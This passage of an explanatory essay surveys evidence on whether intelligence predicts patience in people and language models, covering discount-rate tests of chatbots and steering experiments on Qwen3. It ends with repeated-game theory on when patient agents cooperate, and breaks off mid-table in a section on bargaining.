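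Basile and Toplak also asked their students how far they agreed with statements such as "I only act to satisfy immediate concerns". More intelligent students expressed more concern for later consequences (a correlation of 0.42). Intelligence no longer predicted patience significantly once the researchers adjusted for this concern and for executive functions, which are mental skills such as working memory and switching between tasks. This is weak evidence that intelligent people are patient because they care more about the future. A questionnaire about concern for the future is almost another measure of patience, so adjusting for it leaves little for intelligence to explain. With 99 students, a real but modest effect of intelligence could also easily fail to reach significance.

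The truck drivers show that ability can lead to far-sighted behaviour even when patience contributes little. Most had borrowed the cost of their training from the company, which cancelled the debt after 12 months of work but demanded full repayment from anyone who left sooner. More than half left before the year was up. Drivers in the top quarter for IQ were about twice as likely as those in the bottom quarter to stay six months. Patience, as measured in the experiment, barely predicted who would stay that long. The correlations were 0.06 for β and 0.01 for δ, compared with 0.18 for IQ.

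Burks and colleagues found that planning ability accounted for part of this. They measured it with a game in which a driver and a computer took turns adding between 1 and 3 points to a running total, and whoever reached 15 won. A good player reasons backwards. Bringing the total to 11 guarantees a win, because the opponent can then reach only 12, 13 or 14, and the same reasoning makes 7 and 3 the earlier targets. Drivers who were good at this game stayed longer, and taking this skill into account reduced the apparent effect of IQ. People who plan well may judge more accurately beforehand whether they can stand the job, and may do it better, since drivers have to plan long routes around deadlines and limits on working hours. These drivers stood out mainly for their foresight, though an observer might call them patient.

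### Whether ability causes patience

All the studies so far are correlational, so they can't show whether intelligence makes people patient, patience makes them intelligent, or something else affects both.

Patience could well come first, since a patient child may study more and so do better on tests years later, while an impatient one, like the agent described earlier, may never put in the effort to learn. Dohmen and colleagues think this is possible but less likely in their own data, because their tests depend more on mental speed than on accumulated knowledge. The Connectome results fit the idea better. The tests most closely related to patience included vocabulary and reading, which people build up over years, while a test of how fast people could compare pictures was almost unrelated to it (0.02 and 0.04). But speed was related to patience among the older people in Chicago, and vocabulary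 is also a good measure of general ability, so the pattern doesn't settle whether patience comes first.

Shared genes are another possible cause. Keidel and colleagues report that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in discounting in twin studies. Intelligence is also partly inherited, so some genes may influence both traits without either trait affecting the other. If so, making a person more intelligent by other means would not necessarily affect their patience.

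Experiments can get around these problems by changing people's mental capacity and observing how their choices change. The easiest method is to give them something else to think about. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin asked people to remember a seven-digit number while choosing a snack, which made them more likely than others to pick an unhealthy snack over a healthier but less enjoyable one. Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment in which a similar burden on working memory increased discounting of money. Dohmen's team cites a 2005 finding by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues that a mental burden made choices more impatient, but Benjamin's group has also reported no effect. The group suggested that able people choose better because they have learned better rules of thumb, rather than because they reason better on the spot.

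Even if the effect were reliable, it could show that thinking affects measured discounting but would be little evidence about whether thinking affects pure time preference. A person distracted by having to remember a number is temporarily worse at thinking, but their values presumably haven't changed in those few minutes. If they choose less patiently, it is probably because they considered the later reward less carefully or made more random errors.

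Dohmen and colleagues cite evidence that patients with damage to brain areas involved in reasoning act with little regard for later consequences. Keidel and colleagues report more discounting among older people with mild cognitive impairment. These findings suggest that patience depends on healthy brain function, but damage and disease rarely affect only one ability, so lower intelligence may not be the cause. The findings also concern people who have lost ability, and extra intelligence might not make a healthy person more patient.

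Training studies can test whether improving a cognitive ability makes people more patient. Keidel and colleagues cautiously describe one study in which training working memory may have reduced discounting. Parthasarathi and colleagues tested 154 people and found that those with more vivid mental imagery discounted more (a correlation of 0.25). In another experiment, with 38 people, those who had practised visualisation for four weeks discounted more afterwards than those who had practised relaxation. These results are surprising because Ramsey blamed discounting on weak imagination, and Becker and Mulligan's model makes a similar assumption.

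One possible reason is that a vivid imagination also makes the immediate reward more tempting. Other experiments have found that prompting people to picture specific future events makes them more patient, so what people imagine seems to matter more than how well they imagine it. The study of visualisation was small and needs repeating, but it is direct evidence that a mental skill can be useful for thinking about the future without making people more patient.

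Schooling can change ability on a larger scale. Admission lotteries, and laws that keep one year group in school longer than the last, let researchers compare pupils whose schooling differs by luck rather than because patient families chose more of it. But school also raises later earnings and gives children years of practice in working towards distant rewards, so even if more schooling made people more patient, that would not show that higher intelligence was responsible.

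Lessons in patience test the opposite direction, whether patience helps people develop their abilities. Dohmen's team raises that possibility as a reason to consider such programmes. If children who received the lessons became more patient and their test scores then improved, this would support the idea. If only their patience improved, that would show that the two traits can change separately.

Together, the experiments give some evidence that poor thinking makes people choose less patiently. They don't show that higher intelligence lowers a person's pure rate of time preference, which is the claim that would matter most for a machine with excellent foresight.

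### Beyond the human range

A correlation among people also can't simply be extended to minds far more capable than any person. In the German data, impatience fell with ability in a nearly straight line. A person of average patience wanted a return of nearly 29 per cent to wait a year, and each standard deviation of ability (15 IQ points) reduced this by about 4 percentage points. If the line continued, someone with an IQ of a little over 200 would wait a year for no extra money, and anyone cleverer would pay to receive the money later. The line must bend or stop somewhere, and data from ordinary people can't show where.

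Shamosh and Gray found a hint that the link doesn't fade at the upper end of the human range. According to Keidel and colleagues, the correlation was stronger in samples with higher average intelligence. But the people in these samples were also older, richer and better educated, and there were too few studies to tell which of these differences explained the stronger correlation. It may be stronger because a comfortable life allows intelligent people to act on their judgement that waiting is worthwhile.

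A relationship found within one species can be reversed across different kinds of creature. Large mammal species generally live longer than small ones, but large dog breeds die younger than small breeds. People differ modestly in intelligence but share similar brains, needs and lifespans, and most grow up learning to save, study and keep appointments. An AI system can differ from people in all these respects at once, so a correlation of about 0.2 among humans is very weak evidence about how patient it will be.

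## Tests of language models: whether stronger models discount less

Several research groups have asked large language models the same questions about money that researchers ask people. These models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, and their developers then train them further to be helpful assistants. Some models are far more capable than others, so researchers can compare them to test whether more capable models are more patient.

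### How the tests work

Researchers test language models in basically the same way as people. If a model takes $100 now whenever the payment in a year is below $106, and otherwise waits, its implied interest rate is about 6 per cent and its yearly δ is about 0.94.

A model may give different answers to the same question, and some models tend to choose whichever option comes first. Researchers therefore ask each question many times, swap the order of the options, and find the interest rate that best fits the answers.

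Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They offered each model a choice between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ranged from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They also gave each model a consistency score, which is 1 if a single interest rate explains every answer and lower otherwise.

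The researchers also tested whether the models could do the arithmetic. They told each model to apply a particular interest rate, from 1 to 20 per cent, and offered it amounts close to the point where it should switch. All 15 models that took this test were right at least 94 per cent of the time, so miscalculation probably doesn't explain their choices in the main test.

The table lists the models by company, roughly in order of release. The second column gives the annual interest rate that best fits all of a model's answers, and the next three give the rates for particular delays.

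| Model | All delays | One month | One year | Five years | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 8.4% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 6.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.95 |
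| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 12.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 0.95 |
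| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 |

### Whether the stronger models were more patient

Anthropic's Claude models best fit the claim that stronger models discount less. Their implied interest rate fell from 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. This raises the yearly discount factor δ from about 0.90 to 0.95 and doubles the effective horizon from roughly 10 years to 20. But the fall wasn't steady, since Claude 4.1 Opus discounted more than the older Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI's five models had rates between 3.8 and 6.7 per cent, and GPT-5 discounted more than the older and weaker GPT-4.1.

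Google's models are a counterexample to the claim that stronger models discount less. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a discount rate of 5.4 per cent, while its more capable successor, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a rate of 11.3 per cent. The newer model could do the arithmetic, since its score on the test with a stated interest rate rounds to 100 per cent. GPT-5 did equally well on that test but was much more patient, so models that are equally good at applying a given discount rate can still use very different rates by default.

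Fish and colleagues also gave eight of the models three harder business problems: buying equipment on a budget, matching workers to tasks, and setting prices. Ranking the models by their average score on the hardest versions allows a rough comparison of ability and patience. The correlation between ability and the implied interest rate is 0.14, which would make the more capable models very slightly less patient. Without Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the correlation is −0.18. These results show no sign of a link between ability and patience, but eight models are too few to rule one out.

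Newer models answered more consistently, in that their answers were closer to a single interest rate, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in consistency. The rates also varied little with the user's name. When the researchers tried 36 names on six of the models, the choice of model accounted for almost 98 per cent of the variation in rates. Each model therefore seems to have a fairly stable level of patience on this kind of question, but more capable models aren't always more patient.

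Comparing models from different companies is less reliable than comparing models from the same company, because the Claude models answered with extended reasoning switched off, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview could reason before answering.

All 16 models looked more patient than people. The German adults described earlier wanted an average return of nearly 29 per cent to wait a year. But two earlier models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, looked less patient than people. In research published in 2024, Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh found that both had higher discount rates than humans, and that GPT-3.5 tended to take the earlier payment whatever the amounts. These results suggest that measured impatience fell sharply as models became competent at such questions. After that, further gains in ability made no consistent difference. That would make sense if much of the early models' impatience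 was as-if discounting.

### When the method changes the answer

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire that psychologists had given to heroin users and a comparison group. Its 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in a week, are used to estimate k, the discount parameter in the hyperbolic formula, measured per day. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them today. A Claude model and a Gemini model both had a k of 0.0016, which puts the same payment at about $95.

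The researchers also tested two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), had a k of 0.0025. Qwen3-8B, which is twice as large, had a k of 0.0016. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that models discount 3 to 8 times less than people, but the lower figure comes from Qwen3-4B playing the part of a heroin user. In their ordinary role, the models discounted about 5 to 8 times less.

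The two Qwen3 models looked more patient than people on the standard choices but less patient on a second test. In that test, the researchers adjusted the later payment in each question until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B had an average k of 0.076 and a median of 0.018, both higher than the human figure. Qwen3-8B had a median of 0.057, but it changed its answer in only 8 of the 27 questions.

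Qwen3-4B did worse when asked to reason before answering. It changed its answer in only 10 questions, even though the later payment could rise to 20 times the immediate one. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that $31 offered "immediate access to the money". In another, while playing a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925. Its arguments for the two choices were nearly the same, and both favoured taking the money today.

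The stronger models also gave different results in different studies. The questionnaire results imply that the Claude and Gemini models would value $100 in 180 days at about $78. In *EconEvals*, the six-month rates for models from the same two companies imply a value of $94 to $98. The studies may not have used the same versions, but a gap this large is probably due more to differences in the questions. Both studies found frontier models, the most advanced ones from the leading companies, to be more patient than people, but they disagree on how much more.

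### Models with no orderly discount rate

An agent with a discount rate should want more compensation for a longer wait. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do. They used publicly downloadable models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, with at most 70 billion parameters. The questions offered choices such as $11 today or $25 in a week, with delays of up to 180 days.

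Most of the models failed the test. Qwen3-4B required a smaller extra payment to wait as the delay grew, which is the reverse of discounting. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required a larger one for longer delays whether or not it reasoned first, although it discounted only weakly over short delays.

The failure was partly specific to time. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering simple gambles, it nearly always chose the option with the higher average payoff. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistent in general, but didn't give most of them sensible preferences about delay. They tested no frontier models, so their results don't conflict with the high consistency scores in *EconEvals*. Together, the two studies suggest that the more capable models are the ones with a definite discount rate, whether high or low.

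A test with deadlines had a similar result. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the most informative questions, the investor needed the money within one, two or five years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Only frontier models chose it in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. One version of Qwen3-4B chose it in about half, because its choice depended almost entirely on which option was listed first. With a two-year deadline, reversing the order of the options changed this model's answer every time.

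This test measures whether a model can apply a deadline, not whether it is patient. The right answer is the earlier payment, so a model could get full marks whether it is very patient or very impatient. Even a perfect score doesn't prove good reasoning. The Claude models seemed to follow a simple rule, taking the earlier payment for any deadline under ten years and the later one from ten years on. The rule gave the right answers, but when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, some of the smaller Claude models began to choose based on the order of the options.

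The questions without a deadline are a better test of patience. Waiting nine and a half years to receive $100,000 instead of $20,000 earns a return of about 18 per cent a year, so anyone with a lower discount rate should wait. GPT-5.4 chose to wait in 62.5 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 81 per cent. Two versions of the far weaker Qwen3-4B did so in 94 and 97 per cent. Their higher rates more likely reflect a preference for the larger number than greater patience, since one of the two also chose the ten-year payment 82 per cent of the time when the investor needed the money within two years.

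In the questions without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 94 per cent of the time when that option came second and 17 per cent of the time when it came first. Its average of 55 per cent looks like moderate patience but hides the effect of option order.

### Hyperbolic curves in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether an exponential or a hyperbolic curve better fits how models discount delayed money. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as highly as the $1,000, then compared how well the two curves fitted these amounts.

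GPT-4o's answers lay close to a hyperbolic curve and far from an exponential one. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. The researchers made this comparison only among models whose answers produced a consistent curve.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, reasoning that hyperbolic discounting favours long-term outcomes. But a hyperbolic agent gives the future more weight than an exponential agent only beyond the delay at which their discount curves cross, and that delay can be very long. For example, a hyperbolic agent with a k of 1 per year gives a benefit five years away a weight of 0.17, while an exponential agent with a continuous discount rate of 5 per cent gives it 0.78. The hyperbolic agent gives less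 weight to any benefit up to about 90 years away. The experiment covered only five years, and how well a hyperbolic curve fits the models' choices doesn't show how steeply they discount.

In *EconEvals*, GPT-4o's implied discount rate fell from 12.7 per cent at one month to 5.7 per cent at one year, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the rate for the more capable GPT-5 stayed between 4.7 and 5.4 per cent at every delay, as it would for an exponential discounter. In 12 of the 16 models, the rate was higher at five years than at one year, whereas a hyperbolic discounter's rate should fall. Some of these differences were tiny, but the results don't suggest that models simply become more hyperbolic as they improve. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the most clearly hyperbolic pattern and was one of the two least patient models.

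The one-month rate was higher than the one-year rate in 14 of the 16 models. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models' choices may reflect the inconvenience of a delayed payment, which matters more when the gain from waiting is small. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, although waiting would have earned a return of about 80 per cent a year. Its response gave three reasons: the money might never arrive, the user might need cash in the meantime, and $5 wasn't worth the trouble. Someone with no pure time preference could prefer money now for any of these reasons.

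Enke and colleagues found that errors explain much of the hyperbolic pattern in people, but errors are a poor explanation for the trend in *Utility Engineering*. The more capable models in that paper also had more consistent preferences in general, so errors should have affected them less. Imitation seems a more likely explanation, because better language models are better at reproducing patterns in human writing, including hyperbolic discounting.

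### Changing a model's patience from inside

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made the same model more or less patient without retraining it. They used Qwen3-32B, a larger member of the family, with its reasoning switched off. As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. The experiment had three steps:

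1. Collect the activations for pairs of answers to 400 questions, where one answer is short-term and the other long-term. For a question about planning a project, the answers were what the team could deliver in 30 days and what position it wanted in 10 years.
2. Subtract the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. The result is a direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of answer.
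3. While the model answers new questions, add this direction to its activations to push it towards the long term, or subtract it to push it towards the short term.

In the new questions, a user could take one amount of money now or a larger amount after a delay of one hour to ten years, and asked which to choose. Without any push, the later amount had to be 2.67 times the immediate one, on average across the delays, before the model recommended it. The strongest push towards the short term raised this to 8.34, and the strongest push towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. For a ten-year delay, the later amount had to be more than 56 times as large with the short-term push as with the long-term one. Pushes of the same size in random directions had smaller effects, which didn't consistently match the direction of the push.

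Rios-Sialer and colleagues had some success with a similar method in the smaller Qwen3-4B. Pushing the model towards the long term multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though stronger pushes made its writing worse.

Of the research on language models, these experiments come closest to changing patience while holding intelligence fixed. The steered model had the same training and knowledge throughout, but its choices ranged from very impatient to almost indifferent to delay. This fits the view that a discount rate is set separately from ability.

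However, the long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and less urgent, so the direction may represent these qualities too. The strongest pushes were also very large, up to about two thirds the size of the model's normal activations, and could have disrupted other abilities.

Mráz and Shenk found one such side effect when they tested the model on planning trips of several days. A moderate push towards the long term increased the share of commonsense checks that its itineraries passed, while a push towards the short term reduced it. A very strong push towards the long term also made the plans worse. If this result holds up, patience and planning may depend on some of the same processes inside the model. The evidence is weak because the researchers don't know which checks changed, and a model that thinks more abstractly might plan better without caring more about later outcomes.

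### What the answers measure

A language model has no use for $100, so its choice between $100 now and $106 next year may not express any desire of its own. *EconEvals* told the model that it was choosing for a user, and Mráz and Shenk had a user ask for a recommendation. A good adviser who knows nothing about the client will recommend what suits most people, so the adviser's own patience needn't affect the recommendation.

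Advice of this kind should depend on market interest rates, since the user can probably save or borrow. Fourteen of the 16 rates in *EconEvals* lie between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent, which is roughly what American savers could earn and borrowers with good credit paid when these models came out. Claude's rate might therefore have fallen only because newer versions give better financial advice.

The test with a stated interest rate supports this reading to some extent. With one extra sentence, the models applied any rate from 1 to 20 per cent almost perfectly, so the rates in the table are defaults that a user can easily replace. The models may still have time preferences of their own, because a helpful assistant with strong preferences would also follow the user's wishes when choosing for the user.

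Some answers appear to imitate human choices. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a series of smaller sums available sooner. Asked how it had chosen, the model denied having personal preferences or any use for money. It said that it had recognised a standard experiment, recalled that people discount hyperbolically, and estimated where a typical person would switch. It gave answers based on that estimate, even though it also said that someone with no time preference would always wait.

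Qwen3-4B's contradictory arguments show that a model's account of its own reasoning isn't reliable evidence, but other results also suggest that models can play characters with different degrees of patience. Playing a heroin user raised Qwen3-4B's k by a factor of 1.6, close to the factor of about two between real heroin users and the comparison group. When Qwen3-8B played the same part and reasoned first, it became very patient instead. It chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 that it could have had at once, and explained that the delay might help with impulse control. It seems to have drawn on writing about recovery from addiction. Goli and Singh found that the older GPT models were more patient in German and Mandarin than in some other languages, which is easier to explain if the models imitate the writers of each language than if each model has one discount rate of its own.

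The patience of an ordinary assistant might also belong to a character, the sensible adviser that its developers trained it to be. Such a character could still matter in practice, because a model that manages someone's savings will affect them through its advice, whatever produces it. But the 2010 argument was about what a powerful AI would want for itself, and a sensible recommendation about $106 next year is poor evidence about that.

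Researchers have begun to test whether models keep waiting for a reward, instead of asking them whether they would. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the marshmallow experiments, in which children could have a small treat now or a better one if they waited. It tracks a model's waiting minute by minute, much like animal experiments in which the subject can give up at any time. The test therefore does not rely on one stated choice, but a model that recognises the marshmallow experiment could still imitate a patient child.

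Researchers could also improve these tests by using outcomes that nobody can buy or borrow against. The wider study in *Utility Engineering* asked models to compare 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and found that more capable models ranked them more coherently. Researchers could attach dates to these outcomes and ask, for instance, whether a model prefers a 10 per cent fall in poverty this year or a 12 per cent fall in 20 years. The model might still repeat what economists and philosophers have written about discounting, but market interest rates could no longer explain its answer.

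## Game theory: when patience makes cooperation profitable

Even if capable machines turned out to be patient, the forum commenter's argument would still need its second premise, that a patient agent does better by continuing to cooperate than by giving up the relationship for an immediate gain. Game theorists usually study this question with a simple model, the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

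Two players each decide whether to cooperate or cheat, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows what a player gets, using the payoffs from computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's introduction to the game in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Cheat** | 3 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by cheating than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet only once will therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Their patience makes no difference because there are no later rounds.

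It can make a difference in a repeated game, where the same two players meet in every period with no known end. Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat and then cheats for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Whether you should cheat depends on your discount factor, δ:

1. If you always cooperate, you get 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ).
2. If you cheat now, you get 3 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ).
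3. Cooperating is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

In general, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both cheat. Here it is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. It rises when cheating brings a larger gain or retaliation causes a smaller loss.

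| Version of the game | Smallest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs, permanent retaliation | 0.50 |
| Cheating a cooperator pays 4 | 0.67 |
| Mutual cheating pays 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Mutual cheating pays 1.9 | 0.91 |
| Retaliation lasts only two rounds | 0.62 |
| The partner notices only after ten rounds of cheating | 0.93 |

If retaliation lasts only one round, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation, because the cheater gains 1 now and loses 1 later. The AGI described at the start, which could get 50 units at once by ending a relationship worth 1 unit per period, needs a δ of at least 49/50, or 0.98, to keep cooperating.

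If the relationship might end, players need even more patience to cooperate. A player with a δ of 0.55 who expects a 10 per cent chance of the game ending after each round gives the next round a weight of 0.495, and so cheats. The shape of the discount curve also matters. Under permanent retaliation, a hyperbolic discounter should never cheat, however large its k, because its weights on the endless later losses add up to infinity. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a β of 0.8 needs a δ of at least 0.56 to cooperate.

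Both players have to be patient enough. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) notes that when players have different discount factors, grim trigger is an equilibrium (no player can gain by changing strategy alone) only if each player's δ passes the threshold. If one player has a δ of 0.99 and the other 0.4, the impatient player will cheat, and the patient one, expecting this, should cheat too.

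### The folk theorem and its conditions

The same reasoning works for many games besides the prisoner's dilemma and many outcomes besides full cooperation. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because they knew it long before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the best-known version. If two players are patient enough, any average payoffs possible in the game can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them down to. In the game above, that minimum is 1, because a player who always cheats gets at least 1 in every round.

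The theorem has three main conditions. First, δ must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the game and the outcome. Second, players must be able to see what their partners did. Third, they must be able and willing to retaliate.

Players may be unwilling to punish because punishing can hurt them too. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the punisher loses 2 in every round of punishment while the offender gets 0. The punisher will carry out the threat only to avoid a worse punishment for failing to do so, and whoever imposes that worse punishment must be threatened in turn. Punishments can keep getting longer if players don't discount the future, but with discounting this eventually fails because extra rounds in the distant future add almost nothing to a threat. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of rounds and then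 return to the original arrangement. If either stops punishing early, the count starts again.

With three or more players, the group may also need to reward those who punish. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a three-player game in which everyone always gets the same payoff, so rewarding the punishers also rewards the offender. In that game, some outcomes the theorem would otherwise allow can't occur in equilibrium, however patient the players are.

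Seeing what a partner did may be even harder. Conitzer points out that models usually assume everyone learns of a betrayal at once. He and Catherine Moon studied social networks in which the news takes time to spread. In their simulations of random networks, the outcome switched abruptly between everyone cooperating and everyone cheating as the benefit of cooperation and the discount factor changed.

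Evidence of cheating may also be unreliable. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) extends the folk theorem to this case by having players run a statistical test on their partners' behavior before retaliating. This reduces the risk of punishing an honest partner, but a cheater can profit while the evidence builds up, as in the ten-round example in the table.

Patience may not be enough to sustain cooperation if each player has only a private signal of what the other did. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies strategies that remain best for every sufficiently high δ, and so don't depend on exactly how patient the players are. When the private signals are independent, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to cheat in every round.

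The argument also needs an open-ended relationship. If both players know that round 100 is the last, both will cheat in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cheating in round 99 then can't make round 100 any worse, so both cheat in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that a small chance of facing an irrational partner can restore cooperation in a long game with a known end, because a player has reason not to cheat a partner who might keep cooperating until cheated. But by assuming other kinds of irrationality, they could produce almost any other outcome. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) offers a more practical remedy. Players pay deposits as the game goes on and get back an amount that depends on their conduct, so they have something to lose even in the last round.

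### Why patience does not guarantee cooperation

The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but not that they will. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium at every δ. If your partner will cheat in every round whatever you do, cooperating once reduces your payoff from 1 to 0 and earns you nothing later. Two players with a δ of 0.999 can therefore keep cheating and earn only 1 each in every round.

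Patience can also support exploitation. Suppose player A cheats in every third round and player B always cooperates, and if either departs from this pattern, both cheat forever. A gets 2, 2 and 3 in each cycle, an average of 2.33, while B gets 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1.33. B is most tempted to cheat in the round just before A is due to, but will accept this arrangement if δ is at least about 0.83. Two players with a δ of 0.7 could therefore sustain equal sharing but not this arrangement. Very patient players could sustain even more lopsided patterns, which leave B with barely more than the 1 per round it would get if both always cheated.

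Choosing among these possibilities is the problem of equilibrium selection. Economists often assume that players will choose the most efficient equilibrium, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) that people in laboratory games often cheat even when cooperation is an equilibrium.

One reason may be that nobody can be sure what a partner will do. Suppose you think your partner will either follow grim trigger or always cheat, and you are choosing between the same two strategies. Grim trigger is worth playing only if you think your partner is playing it with probability at least (1 − δ)/δ.

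| δ | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Economists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. In this game that requires a δ of at least 2/3, which is stricter than the usual threshold of 1/2. The stricter test accounts for what a cooperator loses when cheated, which the usual formula leaves out. If the victim of cheating got −3 instead of 0, the usual threshold would stay at 1/2, but cooperation would be risk dominant only at a δ of 5/6 or more. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) also derives a stricter threshold from general principles. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different critical discount factor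 for games in which players can talk first.

This is the best theoretical reason to expect patience to encourage cooperation as well as permit it. A player with a δ of 0.99 should try cooperating even with a partner who is 95 per cent likely to cheat, because it risks losing 1 unit in the first round for the chance of gaining an extra unit in every later round. But the comparison includes only two strategies, and the cooperative one shares the gains equally, so it gives no reason to expect patient players to reject an arrangement like the one between A and B.

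### Bargaining over the terms

Patience can make it harder for two parties to settle the terms of an agreement. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) modelled relations between states in two stages. The states first bargain over which deal to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can break it. Caring more about the future makes the deal easier to enforce. But it also gives each state more reason to hold out for favourable terms, because those terms last.

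This effect can be strong. Suppose one deal would give you 2.5 per round and another 1.5, and you get 1 per round until you and the other side agree. You could accept the worse deal now or hold out for one more round, hoping the other side gives in. Holding out loses you 0.5 now but could gain you 1 in every later round. At a δ of 0.5, holding out is worthwhile only if the other side is at least 50 per cent likely to give in. At 0.99, a chance of about 1 in 200 is enough. If both sides are this patient, they may each hold out for a long time and lose much of what they could have gained by agreeing. Fearon suggests that his model explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the view that a longer future simply makes cooperation more likely.

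Fearon stresses that negotiators often don't know the least the other side would accept, which gives each side a reason to bluff. But *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that fully informed and rational players can also delay. In its model, the players play another game while they disagree, which determines their payoffs until they reach a deal. If they are patient enough, some equilibria involve wasteful delay.

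When the two sides differ in patience, the more patient one tends to get better terms. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) considers two players dividing a pie. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they wait one period and the player who refused makes the next proposal. Each player knows how patient the other is.

Let x be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and y be player 2's share when player 2 proposes. Player 2 will accept any share worth at least as much as waiting to propose, so player 1 offers exactly that, and 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives:

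x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

The table shows the share that goes to a player with a δ of 0.9 against three different opponents.

| Opponent's δ | Share if proposing first | Share if the opponent proposes first |
|---|---|---|
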